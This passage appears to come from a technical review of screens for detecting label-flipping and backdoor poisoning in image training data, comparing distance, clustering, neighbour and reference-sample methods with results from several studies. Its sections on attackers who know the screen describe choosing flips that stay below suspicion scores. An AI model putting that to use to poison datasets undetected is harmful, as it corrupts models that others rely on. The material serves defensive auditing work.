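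Dey and Islam also tested the classifier's loss on each training image, which an auditor can use if they have already trained the classifier. Images with a high loss were more likely to have flipped labels, but the AUPRC was only 0.355 for truck to deer and 0.102 for dog to cat. The dog-to-cat result is poor but still about twice what neighbour disagreement achieved on the same network's features.

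The frozen encoder also took less compute than training a classifier on the poisoned data. The small encoder processed all 50,000 images in under five minutes, about 8% of the time needed to train ResNet-32 once, and the auditor can reuse its features for later audits. A screen on the classifier's own features can't start until a full training run is finished. Retraining on the filtered data confirmed that the frozen features led to safer models, although an attacker can download the same public encoder.

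These results all come from one dataset, one classifier design, one trigger and one number of label flips. The full swap covers two pairs of classes.

### Groups inside a class

Some methods do better on the poisoned classifier's features. Activation clustering, an older backdoor defence, splits the images of each class into two clusters and looks for a minority cluster that might be poison. Within the cat class of the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.903 on those features and 0.122 on DINOv2's.

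The 0.903 shows that the flipped dogs still formed a recognisable group after training. They had probably crossed to the cat side of the network's boundary without mixing completely with the real cats. Many of a flipped dog's neighbours would then be other flipped dogs, also labelled "cat", which would explain why neighbour disagreement couldn't find it.

Dey and Islam attribute the group to the trigger, although no training image contains it. To build its labels, FLIP first trains networks on a copy of the data in which some images have the trigger. It then searches for labels that make a network trained on unaltered images develop similarly during training. The poisoned classifier therefore learns to respond to the trigger, and the flipped images presumably share some feature with the trigger.

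A frozen encoder has learned nothing about the trigger, so its features need not group the flipped images together. On DINOv2's features, the two clusters in the cat class held 47.7% and 52.3% of the images, and the AUROC was 0.122. The clustering probably did put most of the dogs together, but in the slightly larger cluster, which the method treats as normal. Dey and Islam say instead that the split carries no information about the poison, but an unrelated split would give an AUROC near 0.5. Reversing the scores would have separated the flipped images well, but an auditor who doesn't know which images are flipped can't tell that the scores need reversing.

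Spectral signatures, which also search within one class at a time, did not work better with the frozen features either. Both methods use labels only to divide the images into classes, and neither checks whether an image would fit better under another label.

Dey and Islam tested neighbour checks, class averages and SPECTRE, but not the plain Mahalanobis or Wasserstein screens described in the earlier sections, so extending their result to those screens is an inference. It is fairly safe for a Mahalanobis screen that compares the assigned class with the other classes, since that is a class-average comparison with covariance added. It also seems safe for a Wasserstein comparison with a reference sample, because that comparison needs features that separate trucks from deer.

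The case is weaker for plain Mahalanobis distance to the assigned class, which, like activation clustering, doesn't compare the image with other classes. It also divides by the class's spread, which training tends to shrink, so a flipped image could move most of the way into its new class and still score high. SPECTRE is the most similar method in the experiments, and its partial success on the poisoned features suggests that a plain Mahalanobis screen might find some flips there too.

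### Images the encoder doesn't know

DINOv2 was trained without CIFAR-10's labels, but its training data included web pictures of the same kinds of things. A simple classifier that labels each image by its neighbours in DINOv2's feature space is 96.3% accurate on CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam say this is the first limitation they would raise. Medical scans, satellite images or industrial inspection images of the same class might not be close together in that space, and they did not test any of these.

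Classes of skin lesions are much less well separated. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, passed 25,331 skin images with eight diagnoses through the larger DINOv2 encoder. Even with correct labels, the diagnoses overlapped heavily: the distance between classes was 10.88, while the average distance within a class was 26.32. A small classifier trained on these features with correct labels correctly classified an average of 68.4% of the images in each class.

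In the same experiment, making 40% of the labels wrong didn't change the images' features, because the encoder was frozen. But the distance between classes fell from 10.88 to 4.45, because each class now contained images from the others. An auditor with a frozen encoder therefore still needs a robust estimate of each class average.

Li, Zheng and colleagues compared detectors on medical and everyday images. SimiFeat looks for disagreement among the labels of neighbouring images in a pretrained network's feature space. AUM trains a network on the suspect labels and averages, during training, its score for the assigned class minus its highest score for any other class. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores.

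| Images | Label errors | Neighbours in pretrained features | Margin during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| skin lesions | 40%, random | 44.8% | 77.7% |
| retinal photographs | 40%, random | 55.1% | 69.2% |
| prostate tissue | 40%, random | 70.6% | 75.3% |
| chest X-rays | from automatic reading of reports | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| everyday objects (CIFAR-100N) | from human annotators | 79.2% | 74.5% |

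F1 depends on the share of wrong labels, so scores can be compared directly within a row but not between rows. The pretrained features scored higher than the other method on everyday objects and lower on all four kinds of medical image. They also scored lower at every other error rate that Li, Zheng and colleagues tried on the first three of these, and when the planted errors followed realistic confusions between classes.

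The encoder may not be the only cause, since LEMoN, a different method that relies on a pretrained encoder, reached 73.7% on the skin lesions. Still, the results suggest that training on the suspect labels can work better for finding accidental labelling errors in specialised images. None of these tests included a targeted flip or a backdoor, so they don't show whether the same would hold against FLIP.

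*An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) and *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (2026) are early comparisons of ways to find label errors in satellite images. The benchmark uses maps of buildings in which every pixel has its own label. A screen that reduces a whole image to one list of features can't identify which pixels are mislabeled, so the results in this section don't carry over directly to such maps.

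An agency with unusual images may find no suitable public encoder, a possibility that *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) also allows for in choosing its methods. The agency could instead train an encoder on its own images without using their labels. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) cites earlier work in which such pretraining reduced memorisation of wrong labels and better separated clean from mislabelled images. The encoder would be fitted to the agency's images and unaffected by label flips, though an attacker who could also alter the images might still influence it.

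## What the screens assume about the shape of an attack

Even with good features, a screen finds a mislabelled image only if the image lies where the screen's formula gives a high score. *CleanSight* (Fridley, 2026), an undergraduate project at the University of Virginia, compared four screens on four kinds of label flipping, and no screen was best on every measure.

The students used MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their program flipped labels at various rates and compressed the images, and each screen then scored how likely each label was to have been changed. The screens were Mahalanobis distance, Wasserstein distance, a Gaussian mixture model and k-means clustering. Across 57,720 tests, k-means found the most flipped labels overall, the mixture model had the highest precision, and Mahalanobis distance did best on untargeted flips. The project's abstracts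 give these rankings without scores, so the differences may be small. The results for k-means and the mixture model may also partly reflect their thresholds, because a screen that flags more images usually finds more flips at a lower precision.

One member of the team wrote that, unlike most current detection methods, "none of these make assumptions about the attributes of the attack". This seems to mean that the user doesn't have to describe the attack. SPECTRE needs an estimate of how many images are poisoned, and some other defences need a list of the classes involved. An auditor rarely has either, so not needing them is an advantage. But a screen that doesn't need the attack described may still work only on attacks of a certain shape. Ibrahim, in *CleanSight* (2026), calls the team's methods outlier detection techniques, a name that assumes flipped images are outliers.

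### Four premises

Distributional screens rely on some or all of these premises:

- Flipped images lie far from their assigned class.
- Flipped images are a minority of that class.
- The correctly labelled images of a class form one compact group.
- The wrong labels are scattered, if the screen measures distance from the class average, or clustered, if it searches for a group within the class.

The assumption k-means makes about clusters comes from what it minimises, the total squared distance between the images and their centres. The program places k centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats these last two steps until nothing changes. Splitting a large group in two can reduce the total squared distance more than isolating a small group.

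K-means doesn't take a contamination rate as input, but its ability to isolate flipped labels can depend on that rate. Suppose an auditor runs it with two centres on a class with one feature, which has variance 1 in both groups and averages 0 for correctly labelled images and 5 for flipped ones. At a contamination rate of 5%, the smaller cluster contains almost all the flipped images and only about 1% of the correctly labelled ones. At 3%, it still contains the flipped images, but also about a third of the correctly labelled ones, so only about 9% of its members have wrong labels.

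### Flips drawn at random

Distance screens are well suited to untargeted flips. In a ten-class dataset, the flips in each class come from the nine other classes, so the extra spread they cause is divided among nine directions. Suppose flips make up 30% of a class, and each of the other classes lies 5 units away in its own direction. A flipped image's displacement then adds about 13 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. If the same 30% all came from one class, the displacement would add only about 2, because of the masking ceiling.

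This probably helps explain why Mahalanobis distance did best on untargeted flips in CleanSight. The assumption that flips are a minority is also safe here. Even if half the labels in a class were wrong, each of the other nine classes would supply less than 6% of its images, and the correctly labelled images would be by far the largest group. Clustering has a weaker pattern to detect, because the flips form nine small groups instead of one.

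The good results that Chaudhry and colleagues reported for ALED, and most of those for LAVA, belong to this favourable case.

### Flips between similar classes

The premise that flipped images lie far from their assigned class fails when the two classes overlap. In a one-feature example where both classes have variance 1 and their averages are 5 units apart, fewer than 1% of flipped images are closer to their assigned class's average than to their true class's. When the averages are 1.5 units apart, 23% are. Comparing distances favors the wrong label for all of those images, whatever the threshold.

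Dey and Islam ran FLIP on four pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, three of them chosen because the classes overlap. On frozen features, their trimmed class averages had an AUPRC of 0.976 for truck to deer, 0.789 for automobile to truck, 0.786 for cat to dog and 0.727 for dog to cat. Confident Learning, a different kind of method, also did worse on the overlapping pairs, scoring between 0.353 and 0.494 on those three, compared with 0.584 for truck to deer. Because both methods did worse on the same pairs, the overlap is a more likely cause than a fault in either formula.

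The overlap also makes an audit more work. To catch 90% of the flips with trimmed class averages, an auditor would have to flag 69 correctly labelled images in the truck-to-deer attack and 2,082 in the dog-to-cat attack.

MNIST may hide this problem because its classes are more distinct than CIFAR-10's. The CleanSight team named CIFAR-10 as the next dataset to try.

### One kind of image, all mislabelled

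If a labelling team misreads its instructions and marks every pickup truck as "automobile", the wrong labels are consistent and confined to one sub-group of one class.

A pickup's nearest neighbours are mostly other pickups. If the team had mislabelled one pickup in ten, about 18 of a mislabelled pickup's 20 nearest neighbours would carry a different label, and neighbour disagreement would be 0.9. With all of them mislabelled, disagreement is close to zero. Dey and Islam likewise argue that when an attack flips labels in one region of feature space, the flips start to make one another harder to detect.

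Comparing class averages avoids the shielding, but pickups look more like cars than most trucks do, and they may be closer to the average automobile than to the average truck. A mixture model could give the pickups their own Gaussian and then check whether the group fits the truck class better. But the truck class no longer contains any pickups, so nothing in the labelled data indicates that a pickup is a truck. A reference sample with some correctly labelled pickups would supply that information. A Wasserstein comparison of the "automobile" images with reference automobiles should then show the surplus of pickups if there are enough of them.

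These are inferences, because none of the experiments described so far flipped labels only within a sub-group. The assumption that each class forms one compact group can also fail when every label is correct, for example when a few images of deer in snow are in a class that mostly shows deer in forest.

### Poison at the centre of another class

Outlier detection usually treats isolated points as suspicious, but the artificial images that a Beta Poisoning attack adds to the training set aren't isolated. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, found that these images lie close together, near the average of one class, and carry the label of another. An added image might resemble an average airplane, for example, and carry the label "ship". This isn't a label flip as defined here, because the images are artificial. The premises that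 poison lies far from its assigned class and that it is scattered usually go together, but only the first holds for this attack.

A screen that looked for images in sparse regions would rate the poison as more normal than the clean images. A plain Mahalanobis screen would suffer from masking. The poison made up 20% of a two-class dataset and was all under one label, so it was roughly 30% of that class. A tight cluster of that size can't score more than about 2 to 2.5 points along the direction that separates it from the clean images.

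Gulciftci and Gursoy designed four screens around the pattern they observed. They tested the screens on two MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 airplanes and ships, and ran a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-100. Each pair of figures in the table gives precision, then recall.

| An image is suspicious if | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| its nearest neighbours are unusually close | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
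| it is unusually close to the other class's average | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| k-means puts it in the group closest to the other class's average | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| the majority label differs between its nearest 10% and nearest 20% of images | 0.55 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.98 | 0.39 / 0.95 |

The near-perfect scores come from thresholds that Gulciftci and Gursoy tuned on data where they already knew which images were poisoned. The screen based on close neighbours gave perfect results with a threshold between 3 and 5, but missed poison below that range and flagged honest images above it. An auditor who has no known examples of poison couldn't tune the threshold this way, and the right value depends on how densely the honest images are packed.

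The two screens that use the other class's average also require knowing which class that is, but they avoid masking. The poison shifts the average of the class whose label it carries but doesn't change the average of the class it resembles, so Gulciftci and Gursoy measured distances from the second average. Comparing classes also suits ordinary targeted flips for the same reason, since they barely move the source class's average if the attacker picks the images at random.

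### Altered images with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images slightly to change how a network represents them, usually so that the trained model misclassifies one particular test image. Peri and colleagues tested a neighbour check on two such attacks, and it caught nearly all the poison. They concluded in 2020 that the check could defeat the clean-label attacks of the time.

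Later attacks were harder to catch. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, tested three attacks on small training sets with 50 unaltered images per class, using features from networks pretrained on other CIFAR-10 images. The altered images, which made up 14% of the data, showed ships, and the attacker wanted the model to classify a chosen frog as a ship. The table gives the attack success rate after each screen had filtered the training set, averaged over four network designs. Without filtering, the success rate was 100% because the study counted only attacks that had worked.

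| Attack | Neighbour check | Spectral signatures | De Gaspari and colleagues' screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature collision | 8.4% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| bullseye polytope | 66.1% | 55.4% | 4.2% |
| gradient matching | 47.7% | 66.0% | 4.0% |

Spectral signatures also removed many honest images. The final model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to about 65–67% in the two harder attacks, while the new screen left it almost unchanged. A fourth defence, EPIC, which removes images that become isolated during training, stopped every attack but reduced accuracy to about 74% or lower.

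De Gaspari and colleagues argue that methods based on deviation from the majority work only while the poison is a small share of the data. In their small training set, a 14% share is at least 70 images, and there were only 50 clean images of ships. If the poisoned images were added to the clean ones, they made up most of the class, and a screen that treats the majority of each class as correct would have treated the poisoned images as correct.

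The proposed screen computes the mean and variance of the pretrained network's activations at several layers, for each image and for each class. It then compares each image with every class and removes any image whose closest class differs from its label.

An example with one feature shows why this comparison can work even when most of a class is poisoned. The unaltered ships are at 0, and the frogs and altered ships are both at δ. If altered ships make up 58% of the ship class, the class average is 0.58δ. The altered ships are still closer to the frog average, at δ, and the unaltered ships are still closer to the ship average. The comparison does need the frog class to be clean.

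Most of the altered images that the screen missed had failed as poison, because their features had stayed close to those of ordinary ships. For this kind of attack, the images that look normal therefore tend to be harmless. This does not hold for label flips, because a dog labelled as a cat is still mislabelled even if it looks like a cat. The networks in these tests had also learned from the same ten kinds of object, which favours any comparison of features.

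### Screens against cases

The table combines these cases with results from earlier sections. "Measured" entries come from tests of that type of screen on that type of case, often with different features or thresholds, so they are only roughly comparable. "Inferred" entries follow from how the screen works.

| Screen | Untargeted flips | Flips between similar classes | Whole sub-group mislabelled | Beta Poisoning | Altered images, correct labels |
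|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to assigned class | best of four on MNIST (measured) | weak (inferred) | weak if the group is large (inferred) | weak (inferred) | about half found, with ordinary distance (measured) |
| Comparison with other classes' averages | good or poor, depending on dataset (measured) | partial (measured) | uncertain (inferred) | good with a tuned threshold (measured) | good (measured) |
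| Neighbour disagreement | moderate (measured) | weak (measured) | poor (inferred) | poor (inferred) | good in 2020 tests, often poor at 14% poison (measured) |
| Clustering within a class | poor (inferred) | depends on the features (measured) | may find the group but not the error (inferred) | good, using distances to the other class (measured) | uncertain (inferred) |
| Gaussian mixture with class comparison | high recall, many false alarms on CIFAR-10 (measured) | weak (inferred) | uncertain (inferred) | good (inferred) | uncertain (inferred) |
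| Wasserstein distance to a reference sample | moderate (measured) | weaker than for distinct classes (measured) | good if the sample covers the group (inferred) | good (inferred) | uncertain (inferred) |

Comparison with other classes has the best measured results, but no screen does well in every column. Running several screens would cover more cases but also raise more false alarms, and it might not help against an attacker who had planned for the screens.

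### Attackers who know the screen

In all the tests so far, the attacker ignored the screen. Dey and Islam also simulated an attacker who had the defender's encoder and scoring code and chose only label flips that scored below a set suspicion threshold.

When this attacker tried to avoid the comparison with class averages in the dog-to-cat attack, that screen caught 1.4% of the flips. Neighbour disagreement caught 58.5% of the same flips, although its AUPRC against the ordinary attack was much lower than the other screen's. Dey and Islam describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but the test favours neighbour disagreement because the attacker was trying to avoid only the comparison with class averages.

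Their count of available flips is a fairer comparison. At the same allowance, the attacker could place 579 flips below the class-average score but only 5 below the neighbour score. They attribute the difference to the coarseness of the neighbour count, which was a weakness in the ordinary test but leaves an attacker few flips to choose from.

In tests by Dey and Islam, an auditor gained nothing measurable by switching to a screen the attacker did not expect. They removed the most suspicious 5% of the data and retrained the model. Against an attacker evading the neighbour-disagreement screen, attack success was 13.8% when the auditor used that screen and 15.8% when the auditor used class averages. Against an attacker evading the class-average screen, it was 24.2% with class averages and 22.2% with neighbour disagreement, a difference too small to resolve with three training runs.

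Even an evaded screen still had some value. The ordinary dog-to-cat attack succeeded 94.7% of the time without filtering. Filtering lowered the success rate of the screen-aware attacks by only 4 to 5 points, so they can't have reached much more than 30% without it. Most of the drop from 94.7% came from the attacker having to stay below the score. A stronger attacker would probably lose less, since the simulated one could choose which images to relabel but not their new labels, and did not adapt the rest of the attack to the screen.

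An attacker's freedom depends on the source and target classes. For every ordered pair of CIFAR-10 classes, Dey and Islam counted the source images that could take the target label while disagreeing with at most half of their neighbours. The table shows these counts beside the results of the ordinary attack, with filtering on frozen features.

| Attack | Images an attacker could relabel unnoticed | Attack success, no filtering | Attack success after filtering |
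|---|---|---|---|
| truck to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| automobile to truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| cat to dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| dog to cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The count of unnoticed flips separates truck to deer from the other pairs tested, but it doesn't predict how much of the attack survives. Dog to cat has more than three times as many unnoticed flips as automobile to truck, yet the same share of the attack survives. Of the 90 ordered pairs, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam trained models for only one of them, truck to deer. For that pair, even a loose requirement that no more than 90% of a flipped image's neighbours disagree with its label cut attack success from 99.9% to 1.7%.

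An auditor can't compute these counts for a suspect archive, because the calculation requires correct labels. The counts also understate how many labels an attacker could flip undetected, because each flip is assessed separately and neighbouring flips make one another harder to detect.

Dey and Islam cite work by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang as evidence that stronger attacks can defeat screens without formal guarantees.

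### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can detect backdoors in general without assuming something about the data or the attack. They criticize the practice of treating poisoned images as outliers, which comes from robust statistics. In the classical problem, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from a known type of distribution, such as a Gaussian, and an adversary chooses the rest. The guarantees depend on knowing that type. There is hardly any formal description of how photographs are distributed, so there is no agreed standard for calling a poisoned image an outlier.

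They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they added hats to some of the cat pictures without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify other things in hats as cats. But a collection could also contain many cats in hats without an attack, and a detector given only the pictures and labels would have to give the same answer in both cases.

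In the other example, nobody changed the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a test picture made a model classify it as "tennis ball", so an ordinary feature of the data already worked as a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a finding that antlers work the same way for the "deer" class in CIFAR-10. They conclude that a trigger is just another feature, and that nobody can identify it as malicious without a further assumption.

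Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions behind existing defences. SPECTRE, spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean images separate in a network's features. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Some certified defences assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, which Khaddaj and colleagues consider unrealistic because many useful features appear in only a few images. Each defence works against many attacks but fails against those that violate its assumption.

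The argument is about what is possible in general, so a method can still work well on the attacks people actually use. It also applies less directly to label flips. Whether cats in hats are poison depends on someone's intentions, but a truck labelled "deer" is wrong whoever labelled it, and a person can see that by looking at the image. A program that has only features and suspect labels needs a substitute for a person's knowledge of what a deer is. A frozen encoder can provide one, on the assumption that images it places close together belong to the same class. That assumption is reasonable for trucks and deer but doubtful for dogs and cats.

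The same argument applies to CleanSight's methods, which require no description of the attack but work only if wrong labels produce unusual distances or groups in the compressed images.

Khaddaj and colleagues' own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on images with the feature when exactly k training images contain it. A strong feature is one for which a single extra example changes the model a lot. To illustrate the definition, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection method uses a cheaper approximation and removes the images that contain the strongest feature.

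They argue that if the assumption failed, some natural feature would be a more effective trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's images first. The assumption is harder to violate than most of the others because it depends on how well the attack works, not on what it looks like. But it is defined by counting training images that contain the trigger, and a label-only backdoor like FLIP has none, so an auditor would need another way to define the feature before using the method on flipped labels.

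## The verified reference sample

A reference sample is a set of images whose labels someone has checked independently. It provides some of the information that auditors would otherwise have to assume when they run a screen. They use it for three jobs, which need different numbers of images.

One use of the verified sample is to show what each class looks like without contamination. In the one-feature example with 23% trucks, the trucks scored 2.9 with estimates from the suspect data and 25 with clean estimates. Estimating a class average takes few images. If a class has variance 1 in each of d features, the squared distance between the average of n checked images and the true average is about d/n, which is 0.2 for 20 features and 100 images. Estimating a covariance matrix takes more images. With 20 features, a matrix estimated from 100 images makes the scores of new images about 27% too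 high, and one estimated from 300 makes them about 8% too high.

An auditor can also use Wasserstein distance to compare the reference sample with the class being audited, but the sample's size limits how small a difference the auditor can detect. With one Gaussian feature of variance 1, a sample of 100 correctly labelled deer typically lies about 0.13 from a clean class of 5,000. In the earlier example, trucks moved the deer class by 1.15 at 23% contamination, which would be easy to detect, and by 0.15 at 3%, which sampling noise could explain.

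To set a cut-off with a known false-positive rate, the auditor then scores the checked images and places the cut-off so that a chosen share of them, say 5%, score above it. This measured cut-off replaces the one from the chi-square table, which relies on a Gaussian assumption. The auditor should use different checked images for estimating the class and for setting the cut-off, because an estimate fits the images it was made from better than it fits new ones.

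The measured false-positive rate also has a margin of error. If 5% of 1,000 checked images exceed a cut-off, its true false-positive rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With only 100 images, the range is about 1.6% to 10%, so setting a separate cut-off for each class requires a much larger sample.

### What 1,000 trusted images added

Dey and Islam assume that the defender has no trusted images, but in an appendix they test how much 1,000 of them would help against FLIP. They use the trusted images to set the cut-off, which leaves the scores unchanged. The table compares cut-offs set this way with two that need no trusted images: a fixed score of 0.5, and one chosen by Otsu's method, which splits the scores into the two best-separated groups.

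| Screen | Cut-off | Truck to deer: flagged | Truck to deer: recall | Dog to cat: flagged | Dog to cat: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neighbour disagreement | fixed at 0.5 | 2,981 | 91.3% | 2,728 | 67.7% |
| neighbour disagreement | Otsu | 5,746 | 99.1% | 5,917 | 95.7% |
| neighbour disagreement | trusted, 5% false positives | 3,367 | 93.5% | 3,739 | 81.9% |
| neighbour disagreement | trusted, 2% false positives | 1,992 | 75.0% | 1,492 | 38.8% |
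| class averages | fixed at 0.5 | 61 | 4.1% | 3 | 0.2% |
| class averages | Otsu | 1,405 | 88.3% | 1,630 | 70.8% |
| class averages | trusted, 5% false positives | 3,661 | 99.3% | 3,607 | 92.2% |
| class averages | trusted, 2% false positives | 2,457 | 98.5% | 1,838 | 74.4% |

The trusted cut-offs produced false-positive rates close to their targets. Calculated from the counts, the rates were 4.1% to 5.2% for the 5% target and 1.5% to 2.0% for the 2% target.

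However, they didn't improve the ranking. In the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour check caught 81.9% of the flips at the 5% rate and 67.7% with the fixed cut-off, but it also flagged about 1,000 more images. At the 2% rate it caught only 38.8%. Part of that drop is probably because the neighbour count is coarse, so a slightly stricter cut-off lets many flips through at once.

The 1,000 trusted images helped most with the score based on class averages, which has no natural scale. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 was far too strict for that score and flagged only three of 50,000 images. Dey and Islam didn't test whether the trusted images would have helped more if used to compute clean class averages.

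### Screens that run without a reference sample

Most of the screens described so far can run on suspect data alone, but each needs an assumption in place of the checked labels.

| Screen or cut-off | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|
| minimum covariance determinant, SPECTRE | correctly labelled images are the majority of each class and form one compact group |
| Gaussian mixture with class comparison | the true class still contains correctly labelled images like the mislabelled ones |
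| neighbour disagreement | nearby images belong to the same class, and most of them have the right label |
| comparison with class averages | flips haven't moved any average too far towards another class |
| chi-square cut-off | each class is Gaussian, and flips have barely changed its average and spread |
| Otsu's cut-off | good and bad labels form two separate groups of scores |

A Wasserstein comparison needs a second set of images. An auditor without a reference sample could compare one collection site or year with another, but a difference wouldn't show which one was wrong.

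*Poison is Not Traceless* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) presents DIVA, a detector that tests whether a whole dataset is poisoned. A classifier trained on flipped labels may fit those labels well and still do badly on clean data. DIVA measures the fit directly and estimates the accuracy on clean data, because the auditor can't measure it.

DIVA bases the estimate on other datasets, whose labels it flips at many rates. It trains a classifier on each version and records the classifier's accuracy on clean test data. It also computes complexity measures for each version, such as how much the classes overlap, and fits a regression to predict clean accuracy from them. For a new dataset, DIVA subtracts the predicted clean accuracy from the accuracy on the suspect labels and reports poisoning if the gap exceeds a threshold. For example, a tolerance of 5% of a measured accuracy of 90% gives a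 threshold of 4.5 percentage points.

Chang and colleagues tested DIVA on ten real two-class tabular datasets, training it on nine and testing it on the tenth each time. Its AUROC was 0.76 and 0.78 against two label-flipping attacks and 0.60 against a weaker attack that adds bad examples. On synthetic data, with a threshold that passed 98% of clean datasets, DIVA detected 12% of the datasets with 5% poisoned labels and 66% of those with 40%.

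Natural label error caused many false alarms. DIVA flagged 28% of unattacked datasets as poisoned when a fifth of their labels were randomly wrong, and 50% when two fifths were. It would also probably miss FLIP, because FLIP lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by only about three points, while DIVA's accuracy estimates were typically off by 10 to 12. DIVA also classifies only the dataset as a whole, so an auditor can't use it to decide which labels to inspect.

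### How many labels to check

A random sample of checked labels also says something about the archive as a whole. If a share p of the labels is bad, a random sample of n labels contains none of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.5%, a sample of n = 598 labels has a 95% chance of containing at least one bad label. The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when the checker finds no errors. If 300 labels contain no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of such samples.

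A bad label in the sample is not evidence of an attack. If paid workers had labelled CIFAR-10 by majority vote, about 54 of the 598 labels would be wrong by accident. An attack that flipped 3% of the labels would add about 18.

These numbers also hold only if the checker recognises every bad label. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) hired 48 inspectors from three labelling companies and gave each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The three inspectors who saw plain label flips caught 91.67% of the flips. At that rate, the auditor needs 653 labels instead of 598.

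Across the whole study, inspectors also rejected 9.13% of the clean images. In a sample of 598 images with three bad labels, that rate would produce about 54 false alarms, so someone should review each rejection before counting it as an error. Larger photographs may be easier to judge than 32-by-32-pixel images.

### One class, one site

An archive with a low overall error rate can still have a high error rate in a small part of it. Suppose an archive of 50,000 images has one class with only 400. A random sample of 598 will contain about five images from that class, and finding no errors in those five rules out only error rates above 45%. A collection site that supplied 1,000 images will have about 12 in the sample, and finding no errors in those 12 rules out only rates above 22%.

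Stratified sampling sets the number of labels to check in each class or site, so that even small ones have enough checked labels. The table shows how many labels to check in a class or site for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad label.

| Share of bad labels | Labels per class or site | Total for ten classes | Total for ten classes at each of five sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 12 | 120 | 600 |
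| 5% | 59 | 590 | 2,950 |
| 3% | 99 | 990 | 4,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 14,950 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 5,980 | 29,900 |

Ruling out a 1% error rate in every class therefore takes ten times as many labels as ruling it out for the whole archive. A concentrated attack takes far fewer labels to find. At the contamination rate of the dog-to-cat attack, 12 labels from the cat class would probably include at least one dog.

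The sample for a small class can be smaller, because each check covers a larger share of the class. For the class of 400, 211 labels are enough at the 1% level. With ten separate 95% limits, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 40%. For 95% confidence in all ten together, the auditor needs 528 labels per class instead of 299. The auditor should sample by assigned class, because flipped examples collect in the class they are assigned to.

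Balance also matters when a screen compares images with the reference sample directly. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, score each image by its similarity to a few checked images, some clean and some poisoned:

score = Σⱼ exp(τ · sⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the similarity to checked image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how strongly the closest images dominate. The method removes images that score at least 0.5. With 22 checked images (two clean ones from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, plus two poisoned ones), it found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in attacks aimed at a single test image.

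Han and colleagues report that the screen removed about 180 to 220 clean images with class-balanced samples, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 with samples drawn without regard to class. Their main results imply 350 to 500 clean removals for the balanced version on the same attacks, so the advantage may be smaller, but it is still large.

The attacks altered images but kept their labels correct. Label flips would be harder for this method to handle, because the formula doesn't use the assigned class. A checked image of a dog labelled "cat" would raise the score of every similar dog image, including those labelled "dog".

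### What spoils a reference sample

The most direct way to spoil a reference sample is to take its labels from the process under audit. Suppose an auditor uses unchecked images labelled "cat" from the dog-to-cat attack as the reference sample. Dogs make up 23% of these images, and the auditor sets a cut-off that 5% of the images exceed. Even if every image above the cut-off is a dog, it catches only 5/23, or about 22%, of the dogs.

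Checking helps only if the checkers' errors are independent of the original ones. If a labelling team thinks pickup trucks are automobiles, it will confirm the mistake when it checks its own work. Even independent checkers will miss some flipped labels. At the error rates Zeng and colleagues measured, about 2.7% of the "cat" images that passed inspection would be dogs.

The harm from bad examples left in the verified sample depends on the method. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that looks for visible triggers and learns from 100 supposedly clean images. It caught 99.95% of the poison when all 100 were clean and 3.11% when one was poisoned. A method for training on randomly flipped labels was much less sensitive to errors in its sample. It raised accuracy from 70.0% to 91.2% with 100 correct labels, and to 81.8% when 20 of them were wrong. Class averages should behave more like the second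 method, since one bad image in 100 moves an average by only 1% of the distance between that image and the average of the others.

An auditor could avoid manual checking by automatically selecting the images that look most normal, but the sample may still contain wrong labels. Zeng and colleagues used five automated methods to select 100 images from a class where about 17% of the labels had been flipped. The best selection was 93.3% clean, compared with 83.3% for a random one, and three of the five methods did worse than random. Their own method, META-SIFT, looks for a subset such that a model trained on it does badly on the rest. They report perfectly clean selections under a wide range of attacks. But a sample chosen for looking normal probably leaves out unusual images with correct labels, so a cut-off based on it would flag too many of them.

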